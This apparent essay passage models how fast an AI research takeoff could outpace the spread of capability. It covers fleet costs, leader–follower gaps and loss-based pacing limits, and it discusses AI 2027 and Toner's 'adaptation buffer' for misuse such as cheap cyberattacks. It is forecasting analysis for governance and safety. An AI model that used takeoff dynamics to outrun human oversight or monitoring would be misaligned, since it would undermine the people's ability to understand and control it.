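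The open-weight price fell 4.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3.2 and hardware a factor of 1.4. At that rate, the fleet's cost would take 30 months to fall to $100 million. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the price would fall 3.2² × 1.4, or about 14-fold, a year, and the fleet's cost would reach $100 million in 17 months. If algorithms improved three times as fast, it would take 12 months.

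Hardware would respond more slowly. AI can speed up chip design, but a better design lowers rents only after factories have made large numbers of the chips. The access lag includes contracts, safety testing and negotiations, which may not get faster either. Outsiders' wait would therefore shrink less than the takeoff. Outsiders also have to get the new methods, through cheaper models on sale, published research or open weights.

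A takeoff gives the leader more reason to keep those methods and its automated researcher in-house, and to move chips from customers to research. The leader may also outbid others for chips. If this competition raised the cost of a fleet tenfold, which would be extreme, the delay would be 11 months on the middle path and 17 months on the slow one.

Leaders might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Laboratories under a limit on loss could shift effort to reinforcement learning.

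In Ivanov's data, open-weight reasoning models at a fixed loss still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, about half of the 13.3 points the best open models gained without that restriction. If leading closed models behaved the same way, which he considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. At half speed, a one-year takeoff would last about two years, and the fleets expected in months 16 and 21 would arrive during it instead of after it. But the limit might also slow the fall in prices, which would delay those fleets and offset some of the extra time.

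### A constant lag and a growing gap

An organization that begins automating AI research during a takeoff can still be behind the leader. At the trend of 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower six months behind trails by 8.3 points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts Anthropic's recent pace at 29 points a year on its version of the index, which would make the six-month gap 14.5 points. At ten times the 16.6-point trend, the gap would be 83 points, compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

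To stay six months behind, followers have to accelerate as much as the leader does. Open models have been gaining 13.3 points a year, already less than the frontier's 16.6. If the leader sped up to 29 points a year and open models kept their pace, an initial gap of 8.3 points would reach 24 after a year, and the lag would grow from 6 months to 10.

The problem is worse for an organization that can afford only the starting level. If the leader's software doubles every two months, it improves 256-fold in the 16 months before the earliest fleets arrive. Those fleets could still do useful research, but they would use the leader's old methods unless the leader had sold or published newer ones.

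### Three views of the outcome

One view is that spread would outrun a takeoff. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's argument about "meek models" supports this view most directly, since they expect diminishing returns to leave even the largest spenders with little advantage. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute stresses how difficult such control is, noting that even nuclear nonproliferation, which could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The last two sources argue that spread is hard to stop, but they don't claim that it would outrun a takeoff.

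*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which the takeoff outpaces the spread of the capability that started it. The leading firm is only 3 to 9 months ahead, but each month of its lead amounts to more and more progress. It therefore makes little difference that hundreds of other organizations can eventually buy the starting capability.

These views differ mainly on how much more progress extra research effort produces when computing power for experiments is limited. If returns diminish quickly, the leader gains little from its larger fleet and the takeoff is slow. If returns stay high, the leader can finish before prices fall far enough for others to follow. A better estimate of the price decline would settle this disagreement only if the takeoff lasts about one to four years.

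A third view is that dangerous abilities can spread even while a few laboratories keep their lead. In Rising Tide's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes the best model at any moment from a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more and more to train, so few organizations can build it, and governments can realistically watch them. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, soon becomes cheap, however expensive it was at first.

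A cyberattack can also cost far less than a research program. A research program may need 10,000 agents for a year, but a cyberattack might need one agent for a week, which costs $8,400 at $50 an hour. Thousands of organizations and many individuals can pay that on the first day they have access. The ability to carry out such an attack therefore spreads after only the access lag of 3 to 18 months, while it takes 16 to 46 months for there to be hundreds of research fleets.

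Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available. Society can use this time to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts because they let it start earlier. She opposes trying to prevent the spread of such abilities indefinitely, which she thinks would require increasingly invasive controls and still fail.

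The buffer for hacking was only four to five months, the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but defenders with early access could use that time to find and fix weaknesses.

A takeoff would make buffers overlap. If one new dangerous ability appears each year and takes six months to spread, defenders face one at a time, with six months before the next appears. If abilities appear ten times as fast but still take six months to spread, a new one appears about every five weeks and defenders face five at once. Toner says that if several threats coincided with economic and political turmoil within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has little experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans.
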